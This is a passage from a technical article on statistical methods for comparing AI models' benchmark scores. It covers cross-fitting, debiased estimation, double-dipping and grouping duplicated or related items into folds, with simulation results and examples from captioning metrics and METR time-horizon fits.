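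They found a similar pattern in real data on 5,735 intensive-care patients, where nobody knows the true effect. Without any sample splitting, adding a random forest to two simple learners cut the estimators' standard error from about 0.013 to 0.005, a drop that would normally require nearly seven times as many patients. With full cross-fitting, the standard error fell only to about 0.012.

Other simulations with forests gave similar results. *Performance of Cross‐Validated Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation* reports severe undercoverage in every setting that combined random forests with standard TMLE. In *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (2023), performance without cross-fitting got worse as the sample grew. This can happen if the bias shrinks more slowly than the standard error, because the interval then narrows around the wrong value. Collecting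 more items therefore isn't a reliable fix.

### When the residuals can no longer correct the fit

Many estimators also subtract R's average residual from A's apparent lead to correct bias in the fit, much as the average error on gold-labeled items is used to correct biased predictions. This correction works only if the residuals reflect the fit's true error. Rodriguez, Lehmann and Diaz-Ordaz (2026) point out in *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* that residuals computed on the same sample used for fitting may be too small to reflect that error.

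In the limiting case, the fit interpolates, passing exactly through every score. For example, a lookup table could return R's recorded score for any item R has answered and 50% for any other item. If R and A both solve 70% of items, the table predicts 50% for R on new items, so A appears to be 20 points ahead. R's residuals are all zero, so the correction is zero too and the error remains. If the table returned 90% for new items, A would appear to be 20 points behind. In both cases, scores from R that were not stored in the table would have revealed the error.

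Some interpolating fits predict better than this. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity* discusses ones whose predictions for new data approach the best possible as the sample grows. But the evaluator can't identify a good fit from R's residuals because, as *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) observes, every interpolating fit has zero training error. Even a good fit produces an extreme asymmetry if A answered the same items. R's mean squared residual is then zero and A's is $2\sigma^2$, because A's score and R's score on an item each contribute their own noise.

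Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022), in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*, simulated an interpolating fit. They estimated a treatment effect by removing from both the treatment and the outcome whatever the covariates could predict, then relating what was left. Their learner predicted each observation from its nearest neighbor in the data. With same-sample fitting, each observation is its own nearest neighbor, so nothing was left to relate. Whether there were 50 observations or 1,000, the bias was 0.500, the estimated standard error was zero, and the confidence intervals never contained the true effect. Cross-fitting with two folds reduced the bias to 0.017 or less and raised coverage to between 79% and 84%, still well short of 95%.

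A missing correction can also hide a real gap. Chen and Lei (2024), in *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing*, tested whether two samples had the same distribution of responses at given covariates, allowing 5% false positives. They compared a corrected test with an uncorrected one in 500 simulated trials per setting. With 500 covariates and 250 observations in each sample for the main comparison, the uncorrected test found a nonexistent difference 61% of the time, against 15% for the corrected one. With five covariates, the uncorrected test's false positive rate was only 2%, but it detected a real difference just 32% of the time, against 64% for the corrected test.

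These figures measure the effect of leaving out the correction, not of same-sample fitting itself. But when the fit interpolates the data, the correction is zero, which has the same effect as leaving it out.

### Learning what to test from the scores under test

In some comparisons, the evaluator also learns from the scores how to measure the gap. They might train a classifier to tell A's scores from R's, or search for the threshold at which the two AI models differ most. Using the same scores to choose the measure and to test the gap is often called double-dipping.

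Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, train a classifier, which they call a distinguisher, to separate two samples. The distinguisher rates each observation, and the test statistic is the share of cross-sample pairs in which the observation from the second sample has the higher rating. This share should be about one half if the samples come from the same distribution. They warn that training the distinguisher and computing the statistic on the same data makes the test invalid, and they offer single-split and cross-fitted versions.

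Suppose 400 scores fall into 100 groups of four, and each score is equally likely to have come from A or from R. The classifier labels every score in a group with whichever AI model has more scores there, and guesses if there is a tie. It is right about 69% of the time on the scores it learned from, purely by chance, but would be right only half the time on new scores. An evaluator who compared the 69% with 50%, using the usual standard error of 2.5 points, would find a difference of more than seven standard errors.

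The same thing happens when an evaluator simply chooses among measures. If an evaluator tries ten independent measures of the gap, each with a 5% false positive rate, at least one gives a false positive about 40% of the time. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) explains that an evaluator can choose a measure and test with it on the same data, but only if the cutoff for significance accounts for the choice. The ordinary cutoff doesn't, so it fails to control the false positive rate.

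Double-dipping can also make a test too conservative. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), on tests that compare sets of probability distributions, found that reusing the data often led to fewer false positives than allowed and less power. The direction of the error probably depends on what the first step is optimized for. A classifier that learns to separate A from R will exaggerate their difference on its own training scores. If the evaluator instead tunes an adjustment to make A and R match, a test on the same scores will tend to understate the difference.

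### When the answer comes out right anyway

The adjusted mean gap can survive a badly overfitted reference. If A and R answered the same items and the evaluator uses least squares with an intercept, R's residuals sum to exactly zero. The average fitted value therefore equals R's average score, and

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(Y_{A,i} - \hat\mu_R(X_i)\right) = \bar Y_A - \bar Y_R ,$$

where $\hat\mu_R$ is the fitted mean and the bars denote averages over the $n$ items. The adjusted mean gap is just the raw difference, with two coefficients or with 200. In the 500-item example it averages zero, as it should, even though the log scores show a false gap of 0.2 nats. A table of group averages has the same property, but a random forest generally doesn't.

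The evaluator should compute the standard error from the item-by-item differences between A's and R's actual scores, which have a variance of $2\sigma^2$ in the example. A's residuals have a variance of only $1.2\,\sigma^2$ because the fit smooths away much of R's noise. Computing the standard error from the residuals alone would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 87%, even though the estimate of the gap is good.

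Same-sample fitting can also be safe with some flexible learners. Chen and colleagues proved that sample splitting is unnecessary if changing one observation affects the fit little enough and some other conditions hold. One way to achieve this is to average many fits, each to a small random part of the data. With 500 observations and one covariate, they gave each nearest-neighbor fit about 21 observations, so any one observation entered about 4% of the fits. Coverage was 94% without cross-fitting and 92% with it.

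The weight of a score in its own fitted value was thus about 0.04 in that simulation. This weight averages 0.2 in the 500-item example and is 1 for a fit that interpolates. Random forests typically draw a sample as large as the data set for each tree, so this result may not hold for a forest with ordinary settings.

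## How cross-fitting works and what it removes

With cross-fitting, a score has no weight at all in the fit it is compared with, whatever the learner. For a benchmark, the evaluator would:

1. Divide the items at random into $K$ folds, for instance five. If both AI models answered an item, both scores go into the same fold. Some related items also have to share a fold.
2. Set fold $k$ aside and fit the reference to R's scores in the other folds. Choices such as the depth of a tree should use only those folds too.
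3. Predict R's mean score on every item in fold $k$, and subtract the prediction from A's score and from R's score.
4. Repeat this for the other folds, so that every score has exactly one out-of-fold residual.
5. Average A's residuals over all folds and subtract the average of R's residuals, which is the correction term.
6. Compute the standard error from the spread of the same residuals.

This procedure corrects the error in the earlier lookup table example, where A appeared 20 points ahead of an equally good R. The table now contains none of the items in the fold it is used on, so it returns 50% for all of them. Both AI models solve 70%, so their residuals both average 20 points and the estimated gap is zero. The table is no better than before, but its error now appears in R's residuals as well as A's.

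### When A and R answered different items

A plain average of R's residuals is the right correction only if both AI models have the same mix of items. Otherwise the evaluator has to weight each residual by how common that kind of item is in A's set relative to R's:

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A}\left(Y_{A,i} - \hat\mu_R^{(-k)}(X_i)\right) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{j \in R} \hat w(X_j)\left(Y_{R,j} - \hat\mu_R^{(-k)}(X_j)\right).$$

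$n_A$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of items that AI models A and R answered, and $\hat\mu_R^{(-k)}$ is the fit that left out the fold containing the item. The weight $\hat w(x)$ estimates $w(x)$, the share of A's items that have covariates $x$ divided by the share of R's items that do. If 75% of A's items are hard and 25% of R's are, as in the earlier example, a hard item has weight 3 and an easy one has weight 1/3.

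Suppose the two AI models are equally good, and the fit underestimates R's success rate by 10 points on hard items but is right about easy ones. A's residuals then average $0.75 \times 10 = 7.5$ points. The plain average of R's residuals is $0.25 \times 10 = 2.5$ points, which would give A a false lead of 5 points. The weighted average is $0.25 \times 3 \times 10 = 7.5$ points, which removes the false lead.

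With many covariates, the evaluator must also learn the weights. A classifier can estimate the chance $p(x)$ that an item with covariates $x$ came from A's set rather than R's, and the weight is then $\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} \cdot \frac{n_R}{n_A}$. The classifier's predictions should also be out-of-fold, since Karim and Fu got their worst coverage when they held data out for only one of the two functions. In medical-trial terms, A's items are the treated patients and $\Delta$ is the average effect on the treated. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017) illustrate the method for this target and one other in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*.

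If the AI models answered separate items, the standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_R^2}{n_R}},$$

where $s_A$ is the standard deviation of A's residuals and $s_R$ is the standard deviation of R's weighted residuals. If some items are shared, the evaluator has to combine the two contributions of each shared item before measuring the spread. If all of them are shared, every weight is 1 and the prediction cancels, leaving $Y_A - Y_R$ on each item. The procedure then gives the ordinary paired comparison, whatever the fit.

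### The 500 items again

In the earlier example of two identical AI models, 100 coefficients fitted to R's scores on 500 items made A's mean squared residual 1.5 times R's. With five folds, each fit uses 400 of R's scores. The fit for a held-out item is independent of the luck in A's score on that item and also of the luck in R's. If $v$ is the fit's expected squared error on a new item, the mean squared residuals are

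$$\text{R: } \sigma^2 + v, \qquad \text{A: } \sigma^2 + v,$$

so the ratio is 1. This holds for any learner and any number of coefficients. The false gap of 0.2 nats in the log score also becomes zero on average.

Cross-fitting does not improve the fit. With normally distributed covariates, $v$ is about $0.33\,\sigma^2$, compared with $0.25\,\sigma^2$ for a fit to all 500 scores. About 9% of each AI model's scores fall outside the central 95% of the fitted distribution, when 5% should. Both AI models look too unusual, but equally so, which is enough for comparing them.

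A and R have to share the same fits for this to work. If the evaluator used out-of-fold fits for R but compared A's scores on the same items with a single fit to all 500 of R's scores, the mean squared residuals would be about $1.33\,\sigma^2$ for R and $1.2\,\sigma^2$ for A. R would look more unusual relative to its own distribution than A does. Dahal and Chattopadhyay avoid this in the cross-fitted version of their method for checking synthetic data. They use each fit to score the real records in the fold left out of that fit and a batch of synthetic records assigned to the same fold.

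### Three parts of the error

Each item contributes some amount to $\hat\Delta$. Let $\varphi$ be what it would contribute if the evaluator knew the true reference distribution and the true weights, and let $e$ be the error in that contribution from using fitted ones. Then

$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \underbrace{(\text{sample mean of }\varphi - \Delta)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(\text{sample mean of } e - \text{population mean of } e)}_{\text{own-observation term}} + \underbrace{\text{population mean of } e}_{\text{remaining bias}} .$$

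*Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (Kennedy, 2022) uses this decomposition for a wide class of estimators. An ordinary standard error measures the sampling error, which would be there even with a perfect reference.

The bias from same-sample fitting is in the own-observation term. A fit that has adapted to the scores in the sample makes different errors on those items than on new ones, so the two means of $e$ can differ systematically. An out-of-fold fit is made without the items in fold $k$, so those items are new draws relative to the fit. The difference between the two means is then zero on average, and its standard deviation is at most the typical size of $e$ divided by $\sqrt n$. For example, if $e$ is typically 0.1 and there are 400 items, the own-observation term is about $0.1/20 = 0.005$. By comparison, the sampling error in one AI model's average on 400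 right-or-wrong items can be as large as $0.5/20 = 0.025$.

Cross-fitting removes the systematic part of this term and leaves a little noise. Kennedy shows that this noise becomes negligible next to the sampling error if the number of folds is fixed and the fit's error shrinks toward zero as the data grow. The proof uses only a mean, a variance and Chebyshev's inequality, and it does not limit how complicated the fit can be.

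Without cross-fitting, even an accurate fit can bias the estimated treatment effect. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) constructs a fit that equals the truth plus a small fraction of each observation's own noise and treatment effect. The fraction is $1/N^{1/2-\epsilon}$ for $N$ observations, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. With 10,000 observations and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 2.5%. The fit converges to the truth almost as fast as any fit can, but the bias in the estimated treatment effect, relative to its standard error, grows in proportion to $N^{\epsilon}$. In the paper's simulation, cross-fitting with two folds removed the bias and left the spread of the estimates about the same.

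### Why the remaining bias is a product

Cross-fitting doesn't remove the third part of the error. For the weighted estimator above, some algebra gives

$$\text{remaining bias} = E_R\!\left[\left(w(X) - \hat w(X)\right)\left(\mu_R(X) - \hat\mu_R(X)\right)\right],$$

where $E_R$ is an average over the population of R's items. The bias is zero if either the weights or the reference fit is right. If both are slightly wrong, it is the product of two small numbers. In the example with hard items 10 points too low, suppose the evaluator also estimates their weight as 2.7 instead of 3. The bias is $0.25 \times 0.3 \times 10 = 0.75$ points, compared with 7.5 points if there were no correction at all. Halving both errors would cut the bias to a quarter.

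The correction term replaces a single error with a product of two errors. Without it, the bias is the average error of the fit on A's items, even if the evaluator keeps the folds carefully apart. Chernozhukov and colleagues show this with a random forest in a simulation where the true function is smooth and depends on only a few variables. They describe the uncorrected estimator as badly biased, while the corrected one was approximately unbiased on the same data.

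For a confidence interval to be valid, the bias has to become small relative to the standard error, which shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. It is enough for the errors in the weights and in the reference fit to each shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, because their product then shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. With 10,000 items, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01. Only the product matters, so a very good estimate of the weights can make up for a reference fit whose error shrinks slowly.

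A rate of $n^{-1/4}$ is easy to reach with a few covariates but very hard with many. For a function of $d$ covariates that is smooth to degree $s$ (roughly, with $s$ well-behaved derivatives), Kennedy gives the best possible rate as $n^{-1/(2+d/s)}$. This is faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only if $s$ is more than half of $d$. With 50 covariates and $s = 5$, the rate is $n^{-1/12}$, and halving the error would take 4,096 times as many items. Fits can converge faster if only a few covariates matter, but an evaluator usually can't confirm that from the benchmark alone.

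When the weights are large, a small error in the estimated mix can change the result a lot. For example, if A and R answered equally many items but R answered only one hard item for every 20 that A answered, each of R's residuals on a hard item has weight 20.

### Items assigned at random

The remaining bias disappears if the evaluator randomly chose which items each AI model would answer. The true weights are then known to be 1, so $w - \hat w$ is zero and the product is zero for every fit.

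*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) gives a short proof for the related case in which a random subset of a dataset has labels. Suppose R answered a random 400 of a benchmark's items and the evaluator wants R's mean score over the whole benchmark. Each fold's fit has the same expected prediction on a held-out item as on an item that R never answered, because both items are random draws and the fit used neither. The predictions therefore cancel in expectation, leaving the mean of R's true scores. For an item that R never answered, Zrnic and Candès average the predictions of all $K$ fits, since none of the fits could have used a score for that item.

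The result is exact at any sample size, even with a bad fit, which only makes the estimate noisier. It also extends to designs that randomize within groups, such as running R on half of the easy items and a quarter of the hard ones. In *On Efficient Estimation of Distributional Treatment Effects under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization*, Byambadalai, Hirata and colleagues (2025) fit separately within each group and use that group's assignment rate.

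Scores that were already available, such as those on LiveCodeBench, rarely meet this condition.

### Double machine learning and its origins

Chernozhukov and colleagues call the combination of a correction with cross-fitting "double" or "debiased" machine learning. It is "double" because it involves two prediction problems, here predicting R's score and the chance that an item belongs to A's set. The correction gives the estimator a property called Neyman orthogonality, after work that Jerzy Neyman published in 1959. This property means that a small error in a nuisance function has no first-order effect on the estimate.

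Splitting the sample is also an old idea. Kennedy traces its use for this kind of problem to a 1978 paper by Hasminskii and Ibragimov, and thinks the early authors mostly wanted simpler proofs. In 1982 Bickel estimated nuisance functions on a small share of the sample that shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. Schick extended this to two equal halves in 1986. A 1995 paper by Angrist and Krueger inspired later work on splitting with many variables, and double machine learning builds on that later work.

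With a single split, only part of the data contributes to the final estimate. To use all of it, Chernozhukov and colleagues swap the roles of the two parts and average the results. They took the name "cross-fitting" partly from a 2012 paper by Fan and coauthors on a slightly different procedure, and presented the method as both a practical remedy for overfitting and a device for proofs. Their paper circulated from 2016 and appeared in *The Econometrics Journal* in 2018.

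### From the mean to the whole distribution

The same procedure can estimate $D(y)$, the difference between the shares of scores at or below a threshold $y$. The evaluator replaces each score with 1 if it is at or below $y$ and 0 if it is above, and replaces the fitted mean with the fitted share $\hat F_R^{(-k)}(y \mid x)$:

$$\hat D(y) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A}\left(1\{Y_{A,i} \le y\} - \hat F_R^{(-k)}(y \mid X_i)\right) - \frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{j \in R}\hat w(X_j)\left(1\{Y_{R,j} \le y\} - \hat F_R^{(-k)}(y \mid X_j)\right).$$

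Repeating this for every threshold gives the whole curve. A programming task with four tests has four thresholds below the top score, so cross-fitting with five folds requires 20 fits.

Byambadalai and colleagues developed this kind of estimator, a regression-adjusted distribution function, for randomized experiments, where the weights are known. In simulations with five folds, the bias was at most 2% of the true difference even with 500 observations. With 5,000 observations, a lasso (a regression that drops unhelpful covariates) reduced the typical error by 40% to 50% compared with counting scores in each group, and an ordinary linear regression reduced it by roughly 15% to 35%. Half of the covariates had no effect on the outcome, which favors the lasso.

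They also reanalyzed an experiment on 78,500 water customers in Georgia, some of whom had received a message comparing their water use with their neighbors'. The adjusted estimate showed a significant drop in the share of customers using between 70,000 and 80,000 gallons, while the simple estimate showed no significant change.

Fitting each threshold separately takes many fits. The water analysis used 201 thresholds, two groups and ten folds, which comes to 4,020 fits. Hirata, Byambadalai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Scalable Estimation of Distributional Treatment Effects with Multi-Task Neural Networks*, add that thresholds in the tails are hard to learn because, at the 90th percentile for example, nine out of ten training examples have the same label. Separate fits can also contradict each other, for instance by predicting that R scores at most 0.5 more often than it scores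 at most 0.75. Hirata and colleagues instead use one neural network to predict the shares for all thresholds together. It builds each share by adding a non-negative amount to the one before, so the predictions can't decrease as the threshold rises.

The correction can still push an estimated share below 0 or above 1. TMLE, one of the two estimators that Karim and Fu tested, usually avoids this by adjusting the fit until the correction is close to zero.

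For the rank gap, the evaluator has to learn A's conditional distribution as well as R's, both out-of-fold, because the correction depends on how often A would beat each of R's scores on similar items. Right-or-wrong items don't need this additional fit, because on them the rank gap is half the mean gap.

### A simulation with decision trees

In *Predictions as Surrogates*, Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026) measured how the need for cross-fitting depends on the learner. Their setup resembles a benchmark with expert grades on 500 items and automatic grades on 5,000 more. The automatic grade is a number between 0 and 1, and the expert grade is a sine function of it plus random noise. They estimated the mean expert grade, whose true value is zero, by learning to predict the expert grade from the automatic one and then correcting the predictions. They ran 200 simulations for each learner.

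| Learner | Fitting | Standard deviation of the estimates | Reported standard error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial of degree 5 | Same-sample | 0.0449 | 0.0491 | 95.5% |
| | Cross-fitted | 0.0450 | 0.0495 | 95.5% |
| Tree, depth up to 5 | Same-sample | 0.0470 | 0.0422 | 93% |
| | Cross-fitted | 0.0481 | 0.0494 | 95% |
| Tree, depth up to 10 | Same-sample | 0.0507 | 0.0318 | 79% |
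| | Cross-fitted | 0.0580 | 0.0569 | 95% |
| Tree, unlimited depth | Same-sample | 0.0546 | 0.0165 | 44.5% |
| | Cross-fitted | 0.0614 | 0.0620 | 94% |

The polynomial has only six coefficients for 500 grades, so cross-fitting makes practically no difference to it. A tree of unlimited depth, however, can keep dividing the data until it reproduces every grade. Its same-sample standard error is 30% of the true standard deviation. A correctly centered interval based on that standard error would cover the truth about 45% of the time, so the small standard error explains essentially all of the low coverage. Bias played little part here, unlike in Karim and Fu's simulations.

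Cross-fitting made the intervals valid, but the deep tree was still a poor learner. Averaging the 500 expert grades and ignoring the automatic ones would give an estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.055. The cross-fitted polynomial gives a lower standard deviation than this, but the cross-fitted tree of unlimited depth gives a higher one.

Ji and colleagues also construct a case where same-sample fitting does cause bias. Like the lookup table, the learner stores the grades it was fitted on, so its same-sample residuals can't correct anything. Its predictions on new items are too high by only $1/\sqrt n$, which is about 0.045 with 500 grades and disappears as the sample grows. With 500 expert grades and 5,000 automatic ones, the resulting bias is nearly three times the estimate's standard deviation. Out-of-fold residuals would include the 0.045 error, so the correction would remove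 it.

### Doing without folds

Cross-fitting can be unnecessary when the fit is simple, as with the polynomial. The usual theoretical requirement for omitting it is a Donsker condition, which limits how complicated the set of possible fits can be. Regressions with a fixed number of coefficients satisfy this condition. *On Doubly Robust Inference for Double Machine Learning in Semiparametric Regression* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether many common machine learning methods do, and recommends splitting as more general and transparent.

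The limits can be strict even for a lasso. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite an analysis in which, without splitting, the square of the number of relevant covariates must be much smaller than the sample size. With splitting, only the number itself must be much smaller than the sample size. For 2,500 observations, this means far fewer than 50 relevant covariates without splitting and far fewer than 2,500 with it.

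The greater risk with a simple fit is that it has the wrong shape, which cross-fitting can't fix. An evaluator with two or three covariates and plenty of items in every group can reasonably use a table or a logistic curve without folds, then check whether the residuals are close to zero in each group.

A reference learned on separate data also makes folds unnecessary. Dahal and Chattopadhyay did this in all three of their applications, using records that appeared in neither of the samples under comparison. For a benchmark, an evaluator could learn the reference from R's scores on an earlier set of similar items. Both AI models' current scores would then be out-of-sample, since neither set was used in the fit. The correction term can remove any bias caused by differences between the earlier and current items if R has also answered some of the current ones. Without separate data, the evaluator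 would have to set aside some of R's scores for training only to avoid folds. Zrnic and Candès consider that wasteful, since cross-fitting uses every score for both training and correction.

The remaining option is a flexible learner stable enough to use without splitting the data, like the averaged nearest-neighbor fits that Chen and colleagues tested. Tabular foundation models are a recent candidate. One of them, TabPFN, is a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. The user supplies a table with known outcomes, and the network predicts outcomes for new rows without changing its parameters. Keeping the parameters fixed does not necessarily prevent overfitting, because the predictions still depend on the outcomes the user supplies.

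In *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulations of a treatment effect. Every learner estimated both the chance of treatment and the expected outcome. An ordinary regression has the correct formula in the simple scenario, while in the complex one the learners are given only distorted versions of the true covariates. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals from TMLE over 200 simulations with 1,200 observations each.

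| Learner | Simple, no cross-fitting | Simple, cross-fitted | Complex, no cross-fitting | Complex, cross-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 96% | 96% | 5% | 5% |
| Random forest | 44% | 84% | 14% | 47% |
| Flexible ensemble of ten learners | 85% | 95% | 44% | 69% |
| TabPFN | 94% | 98% | 86% | 93% |
| Mitra, another foundation model | 95% | 96% | 91% | 94% |

In the complex scenario, cross-fitting improved the random forest's standard error but not its bias. The standard error went from 38% too small to 8% too large, while the estimate stayed off by 19% of the true effect, so coverage reached only 47%. Coverage in this scenario tended to get worse with more data for the learners other than the foundation models, again because the bias fell too slowly.

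The foundation models did fairly well without cross-fitting at this sample size, and in the simple scenario cross-fitting made TabPFN's intervals wider than necessary. But with 200 observations, TabPFN's coverage without cross-fitting fell to 66% even in the simple scenario. Cross-fitting raised coverage by 27.5 percentage points in that scenario and by 41.5 in the complex one. Weckstein and colleagues attribute the failure to memorized treatment labels. TabPFN scored 0.95 to 0.97 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) at separating treated from untreated cases on rows it had been given, but only 0.70 to 0.72 on held-out rows. So a network with fixed parameters can still overfit, because the user's table is part of its input.

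The same thing happened in a second set of simulations, with 1,000 observations and about 80 covariates. TabPFN separated the two groups almost perfectly on the rows it had been given, although the true differences between them were weak. A model that did this in a benchmark comparison would memorize which items came from A's set, which would distort the weights on R's residuals. Cross-fitting is a precaution against this that adds only a few seconds, increasing TabPFN's average running time from 2.3 to 7.8 seconds.

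## What has to be held out together

Cross-fitting works only if the held-out items are new draws relative to the fit. If the training folds contain a copy of a held-out item, another run of it or a close variant, that item isn't new and its residual is too small, much as in same-sample fitting. Putting related scores in the same fold prevents this. How broadly the evaluator defines "related" determines which population the result describes.

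### An example with duplicated items

Suppose again that A and R both solve 70% of items, and that we use the earlier lookup table, which returns 50% for any question it doesn't contain. R answered 500 items, made up of 250 questions that each appear twice, perhaps because the benchmark's makers merged two collections. A answered other questions of the same kind.

The evaluator assigns R's items at random to five folds of 100. For any held-out item, 400 of the other 499 items are in the training folds, so its copy is among them with probability 400/499, or about 80%. When the copy is in the training folds, the table returns R's score on the copy, and R's residuals average zero. For the other 20% of items, the table returns 50%, and R's residuals average 20 points. Over all items, R's residuals average about 4 points.

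A's residuals average 20 points because the table contains none of A's questions. The correction term removes only 4 of those 20 points, which leaves A with a false lead of 16 points.

| Number of folds | Items with their copy in the training folds | False lead for A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10 points |
| 5 | 80% | 16 points |
| 10 | 90% | 18 points |
| 500 (one item each) | 100% | 20 points |

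Adding folds makes this error worse, although it usually helps by giving each fit more data. If the evaluator keeps both copies of a question in one fold, R's residuals average 20 points and the false lead disappears. The result then describes performance on new questions. The evidence amounts to 250 questions instead of 500, and standard errors clustered by family account for this.

This happens even if R answers the two copies differently. If it solves one and fails the other, the two residuals are +1 and −1, which still average zero.

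If A had answered the same 500 items, the mean gap would be correct, but measures of how unusual the scores are would not be. R's mean squared residual would be about 0.05 and A's about 0.39, assuming the two AI models succeed independently.

### Duplicates in image-captioning data

Real duplicates are easy to miss. A captioning metric rates how well a caption describes an image. Developers train some of these metrics on human ratings, then test whether they rank other captions as people do. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked three collections of such ratings, Polaris, Nebula and Spica, for overlap. They counted a test sample as a duplicate if a training set contained the same image with the same caption and a human rating.

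The Spica training set contained 68.4% of the Polaris test samples, and the Nebula training set contained 50.2%. The copies nearly always had the same ratings, so a metric trained on Spica was trained on most of the answers to the Polaris test. A looser search, which also matched re-saved images and captions that differed by a few characters, raised these shares by less than one percentage point.

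An evaluator who wants to group duplicates has to compare the content of the items, not just their file names. Spica's own training and test sets share no image identifiers, yet 39.2% of the test images are also in the training set under a different identifier.

Retraining a metric without the duplicates is an obvious way to measure their effect, but a drop in performance could simply come from having less data. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared two groups of Polaris test samples: duplicates, and samples whose image was not in the training set at all. For each group $g$ they calculated

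$$\Delta_g = \tau_g(\text{released training set}) - \tau_g(\text{deduplicated training set}),$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation with the human ratings, multiplied by 100. The inflation is $\Delta_{\text{duplicated}} - \Delta_{\text{unseen}}$, a difference-in-differences. A general loss of quality lowers $\tau$ in both groups and cancels, while memorization raises it only among the duplicates.

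Each metric was trained three times on every version of its training set. For Pearl, a metric developed on Spica, $\Delta$ was 6.45 points on duplicates and 1.20 on unseen images, so the inflation was 5.24 points (95% interval 4.08 to 6.42). For DENEB, developed on Nebula, the inflation was 0.33 points, and the 95% interval included zero.

A control version of Pearl's training set supports the explanation. It kept the duplicates and left out similar samples instead, as many as the deduplicated set had left out. Pearl kept its whole advantage on duplicates and had almost none on unseen images. The advantage also grew with each pass over the training data, from 2.5 points to 10.4, while scores on the other test samples barely changed. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the comparison isn't a randomized experiment, but it is hard to think of another cause for this pattern.

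Pearl trained on the released data would have ranked first in 99.8% of resamples of the Polaris test set, but it ranked 12th without the duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues also used cross-fitting to measure how much a fit gains from being trained on an item. They split the training images into five folds and left a different fold out of each fit, so four fits used the image of a given duplicated test sample and one did not. The table gives the average $\tau$ of the four fits minus the $\tau$ of the fifth, in points.

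| Training set and test set | Ridge regression | Three-layer network | Polos network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spica, tested on Polaris | 2.1 | 8.4 | – |
| Nebula, tested on Polaris | 2.0 | 3.2 | – |
| Polaris, tested on Spica | 3.2 | 10.7 | 6.3 |
| Polaris, tested on Nebula | 5.6 | 21.4 | 10.9 |

Ridge regression is a linear fit that penalizes large coefficients. Polos is an earlier captioning metric that uses different image features. On test samples with unseen images, where no fit had an advantage, the differences were within 0.4 points of zero.

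The inflation depends on the learner, and the networks gained more than the linear fit in every row. Repetition probably matters too. Spica stores a duplicated caption once per human rating, 6.4 times on average, and Nebula stores it once. The three-layer network gained 8.4 points from the duplicates in Spica and 3.2 from those in Nebula, while the linear fit gained about 2 from either. Knowing that 68.4% of a test set is in the training data is therefore not enough to predict how much the overlap inflates a result.

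An evaluator who learns to predict expert grades can take the equivalent precaution by grouping the data by content, so that each image stays in one fold with all its captions and ratings. The result then applies to new images. If the evaluator grouped only exact duplicates, the result would apply to new captions, some of them for images already used in the fit.

### Task families

Items can be related without being copies. A benchmark's makers often write several variants of a task or take many problems from one code repository. R's score on an item is then

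$$Y_{R,i} = \mu(X_i) + b_{f(i)} + \epsilon_i,$$

where $b_{f(i)}$ is how much better or worse R does on the item's whole family than the recorded covariates suggest, and $\epsilon_i$ is variation specific to the item. If a flexible fit can recognize the family, it can learn $b$ from the other members. When $b$ and $\epsilon$ have equal variance, the residuals on a familiar family have only half the variance that they would have on a new one.

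Whether that is a mistake depends on the question, because the held-out items should be as new to the fit as the items the conclusion is about. If the evaluator wants to know which is better at further problems from the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified, R's strength in each repository is part of the answer, and random folds are appropriate. If the question is about software in general, the evaluator should hold out whole repositories, because A's next problem will usually come from a repository that wasn't used in the fit.

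Benchmark labels don't capture every relationship between items. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed the scores of more than 4,000 AI models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They found that scores on some items were still correlated even after accounting for a general ability and a separate ability for each benchmark.

### Time horizons as a learned distribution

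METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarizes each model by its time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) at which the model has a 50% chance of success. This requires estimating $p_j(t)$, the chance that model $j$ succeeds on a task that takes a skilled human time $t$. Because each task is scored right or wrong, $p_j(t)$ gives the model's complete score distribution, with human time as the only covariate.

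Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks from 79 families and 26 AI models. They compared four fits:

- METR's original fit is a logistic curve, $\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta_j \log_2 t$, with its own level $\alpha_j$ and slope $\beta_j$ for each AI model.
- The shared-slope fit, which METR also tried, uses one slope $\beta$ for all AI models. It is the baseline in the comparison.
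- The spline fit replaces $\log_2 t$ with $f(\log_2 t)$, a flexible curve that never decreases and is the same for every AI model.
- The task-difficulty fit also gives each task its own difficulty, which varies around $f$ and is partly shared within a family. It then averages over these difficulties to get $p_j(t)$.

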